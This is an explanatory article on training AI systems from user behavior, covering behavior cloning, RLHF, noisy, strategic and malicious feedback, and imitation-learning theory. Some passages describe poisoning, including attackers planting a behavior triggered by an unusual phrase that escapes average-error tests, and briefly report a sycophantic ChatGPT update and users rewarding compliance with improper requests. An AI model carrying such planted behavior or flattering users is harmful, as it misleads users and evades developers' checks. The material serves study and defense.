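# Learning from user behavior when users are unreliable or adversarial teachers

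## How deployed systems learn from the people who use them

Learning from user behavior means training a system on records of what people do, such as how they drive, what they click, how they reply to a chatbot and which of its answers they like. Companies use it to build self-driving software, rank news and videos, and improve chatbots. The records are plentiful and inexpensive to collect, and they can capture preferences that are hard to write down as rules. But they come from careless people as well as careful ones. A driver who rolls through a stop sign, a reader who clicks a misleading headline and a user who gives a thumbs-up to a false answer all supply training data, and nothing in the raw record marks these actions as mistakes.

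In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, live-streamed a drive in a car running a new version of the company's Full Self-Driving software, which Tesla had trained on video from its customers' cars to mimic human drivers. At one stop sign the car slowed but drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, according to Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*. Musk said that Tesla had given the system special training to obey the signs because regulators insisted on it. The customers in this case were the system's teachers, meaning people whose behavior a developer uses to train a system, whether or not they know it.

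### Four kinds of teaching signal

Teachers supply four kinds of signal. A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task, which developers train the system to copy. A correction is a person's change to what the system did. A rating is a person's explicit judgment of the system's output. Implicit feedback is behavior that developers treat as a judgment, though the person didn't offer it as one. The table gives an example of each for cars, chatbots and recommender systems (software that picks which posts, songs or products to show each person).

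| | Car | Recommender system | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | An owner steers through a junction | A listener puts together a playlist by hand | A paid writer composes an ideal answer |
| Correction | The driver takes the wheel from the software | The listener swaps a song out of an automatic playlist | A programmer edits the code that the chatbot wrote |
| Rating | A passenger gives a driverless ride three stars | A viewer gives a film a thumbs-down | A user picks the better of two answers |
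| Implicit feedback | The driver leaves the software on in heavy traffic | A reader clicks a headline | A user asks the same question again in other words |

Implicit feedback is the easiest of these to collect but the hardest to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code editor that proposes the programmer's next lines. The editor reports an acceptance if the programmer presses Tab and a rejection if ten seconds pass without a Tab. It therefore reports a rejection even when the programmer looked away to answer the phone and never read the suggestion.

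Conversations carry more information than a single key press, but they are harder to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labeled the user messages in 109 chatbot conversations. In later turns, more than half of these messages were feedback on the previous answer. Users rarely gave praise and mostly rephrased the request, pointed out an error (with or without a fix) or asked for something missing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had trouble detecting this feedback. It caught only 36%, and only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

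### Behavior cloning, reward models and RLHF

Most of these systems are neural networks, which consist of a long list of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training means changing the weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of predicting the next word in "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first the network's predictions are close to random. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next word, adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable, and repeats this over millions of sentences.

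Behavior cloning applies the same procedure to human behavior, training a model to take the situation a person faced and output what the person did. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) describes a system that takes in video from seven or eight cameras, the route, and the car's speed, and outputs the next steering and acceleration. Engineers don't write a rule for when to cross into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. Chatbot developers do much the same when they train a model to reproduce ideal answers that people or other models have written.

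In symbols, the training program looks for the weights θ that make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is a recorded situation, $a_i$ is what the teacher did in it, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to that action. The sum has no term for whether the action was right. Suppose 1,000 drivers meet the same stop sign and, as in Elluswamy's figure, five of them stop. The network that scores best gives a 99.5% probability to not stopping, so a car that always takes the most probable action never stops.

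Ratings need an extra step because a thumbs-up only shows that somebody liked an existing answer, and doesn't give the network a better one to copy. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an output, and use its predictions in place of real ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with its Meta AI chatbot, whose users can press on a message and attach a heart.

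1. The researchers collected a million examples from real use. Each held up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's response and a label: 1 if the user had left a heart, 0 if not. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they over-represented those messages until they made up a tenth of the data.
2. They trained a reward model on these examples to estimate the probability that a given response would receive a heart.
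3. They had a chatbot write four responses to each prompt, scored them and changed the chatbot's weights toward the preferred ones. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original model.

This last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people, or a reward model standing in for them, rate highly. The zeros include both users who disliked the response and users who were delighted with it and closed the app.

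Paid raters more often see two answers and choose one. The reward model then gives each answer a score, and the training program adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices. In the usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of two points predicts that 88% of raters choose A.

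### What developers take the teacher's act to mean

Behavior cloning treats a demonstration as the right action for its situation. A reward model trained on comparisons assumes only that the chosen output is better than the other. A person who picks the better of two false answers has still made a correct comparison.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put both readings, and several others, into one formula. They treat every act of teaching as a choice from a set of options, where the person is more likely to choose an option the better it is:

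$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The reward $r(c)$ measures how good option $c$ is by the person's own standards, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks good ones. In a comparison, the options are the two outputs on the screen, while in a demonstration they are everything the person could have done, which nobody has listed. Similarly, someone who corrects a robot by pushing its arm chooses among all the places they could have pushed it. Even switching a robot off is a choice between having it stand still from then on and letting it do what it was about to do, so the robot can infer that standing still was better.

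A developer can misread a click by being wrong about which options the user saw. Jeon and colleagues warn that this can happen when the developer never observes those options. If a reader saw three headlines on a small screen and the developer assumes there were ten, the developer will infer too strong a preference from the click.

The other is β, which sets how reliably the formula expects a person to choose the better option. Suppose a developer wants to know whether answer A is one point better than B or one point worse, and sees a person choose A. If β is 5, that choice multiplies the odds that A is better by about 148. If β is 1, it multiplies them by 2.7, and if β is 0, the person is choosing at random and the choice carries no information. A developer who sets β too high for a careless teacher will therefore draw overly firm conclusions from that person's choices. The formula allows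 for mistakes, but any positive β makes the better option the more likely choice, so it can't describe a person who reliably prefers the false answer.

### The training cycle

Developers deploy a model, collect and filter data from its users, train on that data, test the result and redeploy, repeating the cycle for as long as the product is in use. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. Cursor, which makes a code editor, can ship a new version of its coding model every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

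Bad teaching first enters during deployment, through users' carelessness, error or malice. It can enter again during collection, when a developer records the wrong things or misreads them, as with the ten-second rule for the Tab key. Collection is always selective. Elluswamy speaks of 500 years of driving, more than Tesla could ever store. The company selects from it using triggers for rare events, small networks that look for particular scenes, and comparisons between what the model predicted and what happened. These tools are good at finding unusual moments, but someone still has to check whether the driver handled them well.

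Developers can first stop bad lessons at the filtering stage, by discarding examples before the model trains on them. During training, they can limit how much any one source counts. Han and colleagues combined their heart-based reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, both trained on expert annotators' judgments. Their moderate version weighted hearts at 0.1, helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

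The next step is testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that a ChatGPT update goes through: standard test sets, hands-on trials by staff, safety evaluations and finally an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the company compares their thumbs, choices and usage with everyone else's. The A/B test can fail to catch bad teaching, because if users as a group like something they should not, their ratings push the model toward it in training and then count in its favor in the test. Test scores can also mislead for cars. Elluswamy says that a network trained on drivers' data may match recorded driving very well and still drive badly. One well-known reason is that the car's own small errors carry it into situations that those drivers never got into.

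If a bad version is released anyway, the developer can withdraw it. OpenAI took about 24 hours to fully roll back a ChatGPT update in April 2025. Until it is withdrawn, the new version produces data for the next round of training. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the user behavior that developers next train it on. For example, readers can only click on headlines they see, so a recommender that has come to favor misleading headlines will collect more clicks on them.

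*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested the full cycle on a small scale, with small language models and simulated users. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks and the user reacted in words. A judge, which was a separate model, read the reactions and decided which attempts should become lessons. Overnight, the training program adjusted a small set of added weights to fit those lessons. Regular exams on separate tasks measured progress, but the new version was used the next day even if it was worse. In one setting, the user saw only the conversation and could not check whether the task was done. The judge read the reactions correctly in that setting, but 80% of the lessons were still failed attempts for which the user had said thank you. A better judge of reactions would not have helped, because the users were polite and did not know that the attempts had failed. Across 97 two-week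 runs on an online shopping task, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end up worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would mean that more failures always went with a worse result).

### One user or every user

So far, "learning" has meant a change to the model's weights. All users of a model share its weights, so one person's bad lesson can in principle affect all of them.

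Chatbots also adapt without any change to their weights. A chatbot works from the conversation so far each time it writes a reply, so a complaint in the third message can alter the fourth answer. The effect disappears in a new conversation unless the product keeps notes on the user. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a research chatbot from Meta that adapted in both ways. It stored facts, such as the color of a user's cat, in a written memory, and its weights changed only when the researchers retrained it in large batches. Recommender systems mix the two more thoroughly, because a click can change what one person sees next and also be used, along with everyone else's clicks, the next time the company trains the shared model.

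A person who misleads a chatbot within one conversation mostly harms their own results, but the damage spreads to other users if the developer later trains on the transcript. Even sincere feedback can cause this problem, because some of it applies only to the person who gave it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The complaint is good feedback for that user but a poor reason to make every pasta recipe vegan. The researchers had a language model sort complaints from real conversations into those that should apply to anyone asking the same question and those that should not. It put 47.9% in the first group, and a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its verdicts. Roughly half of sincere, accurate complaints would therefore be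 bad lessons for a model if a developer trained on them.

### Paid raters and ordinary users

Paid raters and users both teach chatbots, but under very different conditions. Raters follow written guidelines, and their employer can train them, have several of them judge the same answer, compare their judgments and dismiss the careless ones.

Ordinary users are neither instructed nor vetted, and each usually rates an answer that nobody else has seen, so there is no other rating to compare theirs with. But there are many of them, and they have a real stake in the result. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators do not represent the people who actually use a chatbot, whose goals and values differ from the annotators' guidelines. The argument is fair for taste and usefulness, but less convincing for requests that a chatbot ought to refuse, because Liu and colleagues found users praising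 models for going along with improper ones. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that when Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the public, about 30% of participants were adversarial or sent toxic messages, and only 31% of users left any thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

Many users also do not know that they are teaching. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, conversations with ChatGPT may be used to train its models unless the user opts out. Even then, rating a response with a thumbs up or down can submit the entire conversation for training. Business customers are opted out by default. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes how Anthropic changed the default for its chatbot Claude in 2025. The company previously trained on a user's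 chats only if the user had opted in, but now it may do so unless the user opts out.

Tesla promises in its *Customer Privacy Notice* that camera clips for training leave the car only with the owner's consent, last at most 30 seconds and are not linked to the owner or the vehicle. This is good for privacy but makes quality control harder, because without that link Tesla cannot give less weight to clips from drivers with bad records.

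How much does the quality of the teachers limit what a system can learn from them? The stop-sign car suggests that it limits learning a lot, but a thousand drivers who each make different mistakes might together still teach good driving. And how can a developer find and remove bad teaching when the people who supplied it are anonymous, often sincere, and sometimes trying to avoid detection?

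## Random, systematic, strategic and malicious errors

Whether a system can learn good driving from a thousand drivers who make different mistakes depends on how those mistakes are related. A random error, such as accidentally pressing the wrong button, has no consistent direction and is independent of other teachers' mistakes. In a systematic error, many teachers err in the same direction, for example by rolling through stop signs. A strategic teacher shapes their behavior or ratings to get the result they want from the system. A malicious teacher gives feedback to make the system worse or to plant a behavior in it.

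"Random" and "systematic" describe patterns in the data, while "strategic" and "malicious" describe a person's intent. Developers usually see only the data, so they may be unable to tell which term applies.

### Hard cases

A bored rater who always picks the first of two answers can produce random or systematic error, depending on how the developer's software orders the answers. If the software shuffles the order separately for each rater, the first answer is the better one about half the time, so the bored rater's choices are no more informative than coin flips and the error is random. If the software shows everyone the same order, all the bored raters make the same mistakes on the same pairs, and the error is systematic. For example, if a new model's answer always comes first, they all vote for the new model.

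A sincere rater who believes that people use only a tenth of their brains will mark down correct answers on the subject every time. If nobody else in a large pool believes this, the other raters outvote the mistake, and it does about as much harm as random error. If many raters believe it, the error is systematic. Even one rater's false belief can matter if that rater supplies much of the data.

A fan who rates everything from one phone maker highly may love the phones. If the system's purpose is to predict what people like, those ratings aren't errors. If the fan gives top marks to a phone they dislike to push it up the rankings, the rating is strategic. The difference is whether the fan would give the same rating if it had no effect on anyone else, and a developer can't tell this from the rating.

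Someone who teaches a chatbot insults so that it will repeat them to strangers is malicious. If someone types the same insults to amuse a friend, without knowing that the company trains on its chats, the training data is the same but the user is not malicious in this sense. A prankster who hopes to ruin a chatbot by clicking thumbs-up and thumbs-down at random adds only random error.

Raters with no real opinion are another doubtful case. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that their answers do not scatter randomly. It cites sixty years of behavioral research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or made one up on the spot from cues in the context. In two RLHF datasets, raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6%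 of prompts and shifted mean ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters' answers had scattered around the same average as everyone else's, dropping them would have changed the averages very little.

### Label tables and the constant liar

A label table lists, for each true label, the probability that the teacher will give each possible label. It can therefore describe even a teacher who reliably prefers the false answer.

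| Teacher | True label | Gives "good" | Gives "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Good | 100% | 0% |
| | Bad | 0% | 100% |
| Answers at random | Good | 50% | 50% |
| | Bad | 50% | 50% |
| Flips every label | Good | 0% | 100% |
| | Bad | 100% | 0% |

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses tables like these to simulate helpful, lazy and hostile chatbot users.

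A teacher's labels are informative if good and bad answers have different chances of being approved. Someone who labels at random or approves everything provides no information, because their labels don't depend on the answer. Someone who always lies provides as much information as a perfect teacher, since a developer who knows about the lying can reverse every label and get perfect data. Likewise, a person who flips 90% of labels is as useful as one who gets 90% right, provided the developer knows to reverse them.

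Developers can also correct for partial unreliability. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained software agents to carry out tasks on a computer. Their teacher was another model, which looked at the final screen and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge approves a failure and $q$ the probability that it rejects a success. If $x$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, the corrected reward is

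$$\hat{r} = \frac{x - p}{1 - p - q}$$

If the judge approves 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an approval and −0.14 for a rejection. Successes then average 1 and failures 0, as they would with a perfect judge. Agents trained on corrected rewards succeeded 5.1 percentage points more often than agents trained on the raw judgments.

Sumyk and Kosovan assume that $p + q$ is less than 1, but the formula also works for the constant liar. With $p = q = 1$, it becomes $1 - x$, which is the reversed label. For the random teacher, the denominator is zero, so no correction exists.

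Correcting for a liar requires knowing their error rates, though. Sumyk and Kosovan measured their judge's error rates on a separate set of tasks whose true outcomes they had labeled. Angluin and Laird (1988) pointed out in *Learning From Noisy Examples* that, without some known answers, a teacher who lies 90% of the time looks just like one who is right 90% of the time about the opposite rule. A developer can sometimes estimate a rater's error rates from how often they agree with other raters, but this fails if most of the raters lie. The error rates must also be constant, because a single set of rates can't correct a person who is honest about recipes and lies about elections.

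### When more raters help

Random errors cancel out because independent raters rarely all make the same one. Suppose three raters judge an answer and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

With 11 raters the figure rises to 92%, and with enough of them it gets as close to 100% as anyone likes.

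Now suppose all the raters share one false belief, which makes them all wrong on one question in five. On the rest, each rater is independently right 87.5% of the time, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. A developer who looked only at individual accuracy would see no difference from the first group.

| Number of raters | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, one shared false belief |
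|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 80% |

Adding raters averages out their independent mistakes but doesn't correct a misconception they share. If the misconception is common but not universal, adding raters can make the majority answer less accurate. When each rater has only a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority of three is right 35% of the time and the majority of 11 only 25%.

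For a majority vote, the overall error rate matters less than whether most raters get a particular kind of question wrong. Error rates vary by question because some questions are harder than others. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes a standard model of this variation, Massart noise, in which each question has its own error rate, always below one half. Under that condition, a large enough panel gets every question right.

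Averages of scores are easier to distort than votes. If 30% of raters add two points to any long answer, the average for long answers is 0.6 points too high, however many raters the developer hires.

### Random flips: learning at any rate below one half

A chatbot user usually rates an answer that nobody else has seen, so a majority vote can't correct a wrong rating. Angluin and Laird showed that a learner can still cancel out random errors by pooling different examples. They imagine a customs official who wants a rule for recognizing smugglers on sight. During training, officers search every traveler and record who is smuggling. Each record has an independent probability $r$ of being wrong, perhaps because an officer overlooked a stash.

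The official has a list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest records. Consider a rule that is wrong about a share $d$ of travelers. It disagrees with a record if the rule is wrong and the record right, which has probability $d(1-r)$, or if the rule is right and the record wrong, which has probability $(1-d)r$. The total is

$$d(1-r) + (1-d)r = r + d(1-2r)$$

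The correct rule has $d = 0$ and disagrees with a share $r$ of the records. If $r$ is below one half, every worse rule disagrees with a larger share. Random flips therefore leave the ranking of the rules unchanged but multiply the gaps between their disagreement rates by $1-2r$.

A 40% flip rate shrinks the gap to one fifth of its original size, since $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the smaller gap takes 25 times as many. At a 45% flip rate it takes 100 times as many, and at 49% it takes 2,500. At 50% the labels are random, and no amount of data is enough.

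In the version that Diochnos proves, the number of examples that suffices is

$$m = \frac{2}{e^2(1-2r)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate rules, $e$ is the error the learner must get below and δ is the acceptable chance of failing to do so. If there are a million rules, the target error is 5% and the acceptable chance of failure is 1%, about 15,000 examples are enough when flips are very rare and about 382,000 when 40% of labels flip. Laird later showed that fewer will do.

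The learner doesn't need to know $r$ beforehand. With enough data, the share of records that the best rule disagrees with is an estimate of the flip rate. But this assumes that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. Otherwise the official can't tell whether the disagreements come from bad records or from a bad list of rules.

### Malicious examples: a limit just below the target error

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a much harsher case, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had introduced. With probability $r$, an adversary replaces the next example with anything at all, choosing both the situation and the label. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can then guarantee an error below $e$ unless

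$$r < \frac{e}{1+e}$$

For a target error of 5%, this limit is about 4.8%.

A driving example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose 10,000 honest recordings include 500 in which an ambulance comes up behind the car and the driver correctly pulls over. Attackers add 500 recordings of the same scene in which the driver carries on, making up 4.8% of the new total. The learner now has 500 ambulance scenes with each action. If carrying on had been right, attackers could have added 500 recordings of drivers pulling over, and the data would have been identical. So no method can work out from these recordings which action is correct, and a wrong guess leads to a 5% error rate. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the attackers' recordings increase in proportion.

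In this worst case, a learner can improve only by guessing at random. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) gives an algorithm for learners that may randomize their answers. Its error comes as close as desired to half the lowest error that a fixed rule can guarantee, and the paper cites an earlier proof that no learner can do better. In the driving example, the car would toss a coin whenever it saw an ambulance. It would be wrong in 2.5% of all scenes, but in half of those with an ambulance.

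A learner can learn despite 40% random flips but not 5% malicious examples because the malicious attacker chooses where the errors fall. Diochnos also analyzes an adversary who may choose false labels, but only on examples picked by chance. Learning is then possible at any rate below one half, as with random flips, because honest labels still outnumber false ones on every kind of question. An attacker who could relabel any of the 10,000 honest recordings would need to change only 251 of the ambulance scenes, or 2.5% of the data, to put the wrong action in the majority. Diochnos constructs a case in which corrupting slightly more than $e/2$ of the labels defeats a learner that picks the best-fitting rule.

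If 500 honest drivers believe they should keep driving in front of an ambulance, the learner gets the same recordings as it would from the attackers. A dataset with 95% correct examples can therefore be excellent or useless for a given situation, depending on whether the other 5% are spread out or concentrated in that situation.

Kearns and Li also found that a learner can tolerate far fewer random flips when it sees only examples marked as positive. For almost any set of rules, the limit drops from one half to the same $e/(1+e)$, because the learner has no correct negative examples to outweigh a false positive one. A product with a like button but no dislike button is close to this situation.

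### What the theorems leave out

The malicious limit is a worst case. Kearns and Li give their adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the correct rule and of the learner's internal state. They also require the learner to succeed however situations are distributed, so the adversary can choose a convenient distribution, such as one where a single scene makes up exactly 5% of the data. Few malicious users have these advantages. But the limit doesn't depend entirely on contrived data. *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (2013) notes that it still holds for rules that draw a straight boundary through evenly spread data. Kearns and Li also proved that, with enough data, a learner that picks the best-fitting rule reaches its target whatever the errors are like, provided they affect a share of examples smaller than $e/4$, which is 1.25%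 for a 5% target.

These theorems describe large neural networks poorly. They concern yes-or-no labels and a learner that searches a list of rules for the one with the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird showed that this search is intractable in general, and network training doesn't perform it. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, and a large network can memorize individual wrong labels. A network with a billion 16-bit weights also has so many possible rules that the sample-size formula gives about nine trillion examples for 5% error, even with almost no flipped labels, whereas networks learn useful behavior from far fewer.

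The malicious limit can be too pessimistic because its proof assumes that the learner has no other way to tell which rule is right. A model that has already read a large share of the internet has probably learned that cars pull over for ambulances, and 500 false recordings may not be enough to change that. However, the target $e$ is an average over all situations, so it can hide rare failures. If an attacker plants a behavior that appears only after one unusual phrase, the average error barely changes, and a chatbot could meet a very strict target while still having the planted behavior. For these systems, the theorems are a better guide to which patterns of error are dangerous than to how many bad examples a developer can tolerate.

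### Strategic ratings and the price of truthfulness

Strategic teachers give false feedback to make the system suit them, not to make it fail. Suppose Ann and Ben each score how formal a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Ann wants 6 and Ben wants 2, so honest scores give 4. If Ann says 10 instead, the average is 6, which is what she wanted. Ben can reply by saying 0, which brings it down to 5. The developer then sees scores of 10 and 0, and can't tell from them that Ann wants 6 and Ben wants 2.

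Raters can still vote strategically when they are asked to choose between two answers. Standard RLHF in effect uses a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an answer scores higher the more often it beats other answers. A rater can therefore help her favorite answer by voting against its closest rival in every comparison, even when she thinks the other answer is worse. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their ratings. This assumption seems right for a small panel or an organized campaign. One user among millions has little to gain from giving dishonest feedback to a shared model, though people do click strategically to shape their own feeds, where they can see the effect.

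*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what strategic raters can do to RLHF. In a chatbot version of its two-person example, one rater cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on each, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the system learns to give A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, their apparent value for A drops to 0, A's total falls to 0.5, and the system learns to give B. The first rater's actual benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other's falls from 0.5 to 0.

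The damage can be far greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case where one rater disagrees with all the others and claims to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody, such as the number of emoji. If this rater's preferred answer is full of emoji, the false claim can outweigh everyone else's real preferences, and the group gets almost none of the benefit it could have had.

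A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve only about $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit, or about 1% with 100 raters. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that if a voting rule has three or more possible winners, doesn't use randomness and gives nobody a reason to lie, then it always picks the favorite of one fixed voter. That favorite may be worth 1 to that voter and nothing to anyone else, while another option is worth almost 1 to everybody. Picking the favorite then gives a total benefit of 1, while the other option would give almost $k$.

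Choosing the voter by lot is fairer but can still lead to a poor outcome. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a strategyproof method. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report counts only when it alone decides the outcome. But if every rater has a different favorite and they all like the same second choice almost as much, the lottery never selects that second choice. All of these are worst cases, and following one rater does little harm when raters mostly agree.

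Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids most of this loss but leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It uses the median, the middle value when scores are in order. If a third person, Cal, wants a formality of 3, the honest scores are 2, 3 and 6, and the median is 3. If Ann changes her 6 to a 10, the average rises from 3.7 to 5 but the median stays at 3. The method estimates how much each rater cares about each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and then looks for the behavior that does best under a cautious reading of those estimates. Raters can still gain slightly by lying because the estimates are imperfect, but the maximum gain halves when each rater supplies four times as many ratings.

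This guarantee requires that the system can adjust each feature independently. The choice between A and B breaks that condition, because more accuracy means less warmth. The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If 60 raters mildly dislike emoji (−1) and 40 love them (+4), the average is +1 and the median is −1. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that their method approaches the best possible result as raters and ratings increase, but this can't hold when tastes are this lopsided, because adding people in the same proportions doesn't narrow the gap between the median and the average. Finally, the developer has to collect many ratings from each person and know which ones came from the same person. That is feasible with paid raters, but not with anonymous users who leave a single thumbs-up.

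## Whether a learner can do better than its teachers

It may seem obvious that a system trained to copy people can't do better than the people it copies. But the claim depends on five premises about the student, meaning the system that learns:

1. Training rewards the student for resembling its teachers and for nothing else.
2. The student knows nothing about the task beyond what these teachers' behavior shows.
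3. In any given situation, each teacher is equally likely to have supplied the example.
4. The student takes each action as often as its teachers did.
5. The student meets the same situations as its teachers.

If all five hold, a perfect copy of $k$ teachers performs like a teacher drawn at random. Its expected score is therefore the average of theirs:

$$R_{\text{student}} = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_k}{k} \le \max_i R_i$$

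In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that a student learning from unlimited data can't beat its best teacher, and does worse than that teacher whenever the teachers differ in skill.

Developers can get past this limit by making any of the first four premises false. The fifth often fails without their intervention, which usually makes the student worse.

### Why a copy can be worse than its teacher

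Suppose a car gets one in a thousand steering decisions wrong in situations its teachers encountered. If errors didn't affect later decisions, a drive of 100 decisions would contain 0.1 errors on average. But suppose the first error puts the car somewhere its teachers never were, such as halfway onto the verge, and it then gets every later decision wrong because it has no example to copy. A drive of 100 decisions now contains about 4.9 errors on average, and doubling the length to 200 decisions almost quadruples the errors, to about 18.8.

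Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on this damage. Let $T$ be the number of steps in the task, each costing at most 1, and let ε be the share of the teacher's situations in which the student acts differently from the teacher. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J_{\text{student}} \le J_{\text{teacher}} + T^2\varepsilon$$

The loss really does grow with the square of the length in some tasks, so no better general guarantee is possible from ε alone.

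More demonstrations from a good teacher may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human player. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Extra laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. The same thing happened in a Super Mario game. The expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the program trained to copy it got stuck whenever it was right against one.

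Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the student on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off. Ross and colleagues also proved a better guarantee, that the extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$ apart from a small constant, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in situations that the student itself meets. The number $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On a wide road an expert can steer back within seconds, so $u$ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. On a cliff road one wrong action can ruin the rest of the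 drive, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain copying.

Software agents have the same problem, because one early mistake can send the rest of a long task in the wrong direction. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small language models to fix bugs in real code, with a larger model as the teacher. At each turn, either the teacher or the student acted, chosen at random, with the teacher chosen less often as training went on. Even when the student acted, the teacher supplied the action for it to learn. A student with four billion weights solved 27.3% of the test problems, compared with 22.9% after plain copying. With eight billion weights, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%.

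They also measured how much the smaller student's behavior differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. With plain copying, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a simpler variant, in which the student works alone until a random turn and then the expert finishes the job. Nobody tells the expert that another model took the earlier steps. The handoff resembles a driver taking over from self-driving software, except that a driver does so only after noticing something wrong, so the software gets no correction for the small drifts that drivers tolerate.

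*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behavior cloning can often avoid quadratic growth in loss, which researchers had for years thought unavoidable. With the standard formula for behavior cloning and the same weights at every step, the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task, provided that the network can represent the teacher exactly and the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation. DAgger can't improve on that without further assumptions. Human teachers are less consistent, though, and Foster and colleagues found that when teachers vary, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

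Steering is harder to copy than a choice between buttons, because the learner's steering angle is always at least slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. Their proof covers learners that respond smoothly to the situation and don't randomize in complicated ways. Planning several actions at a time can help, and so can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. This is a reason to prefer a mixed group of drivers to one flawless driver, because people who wander a little in their lane also show how to get back.

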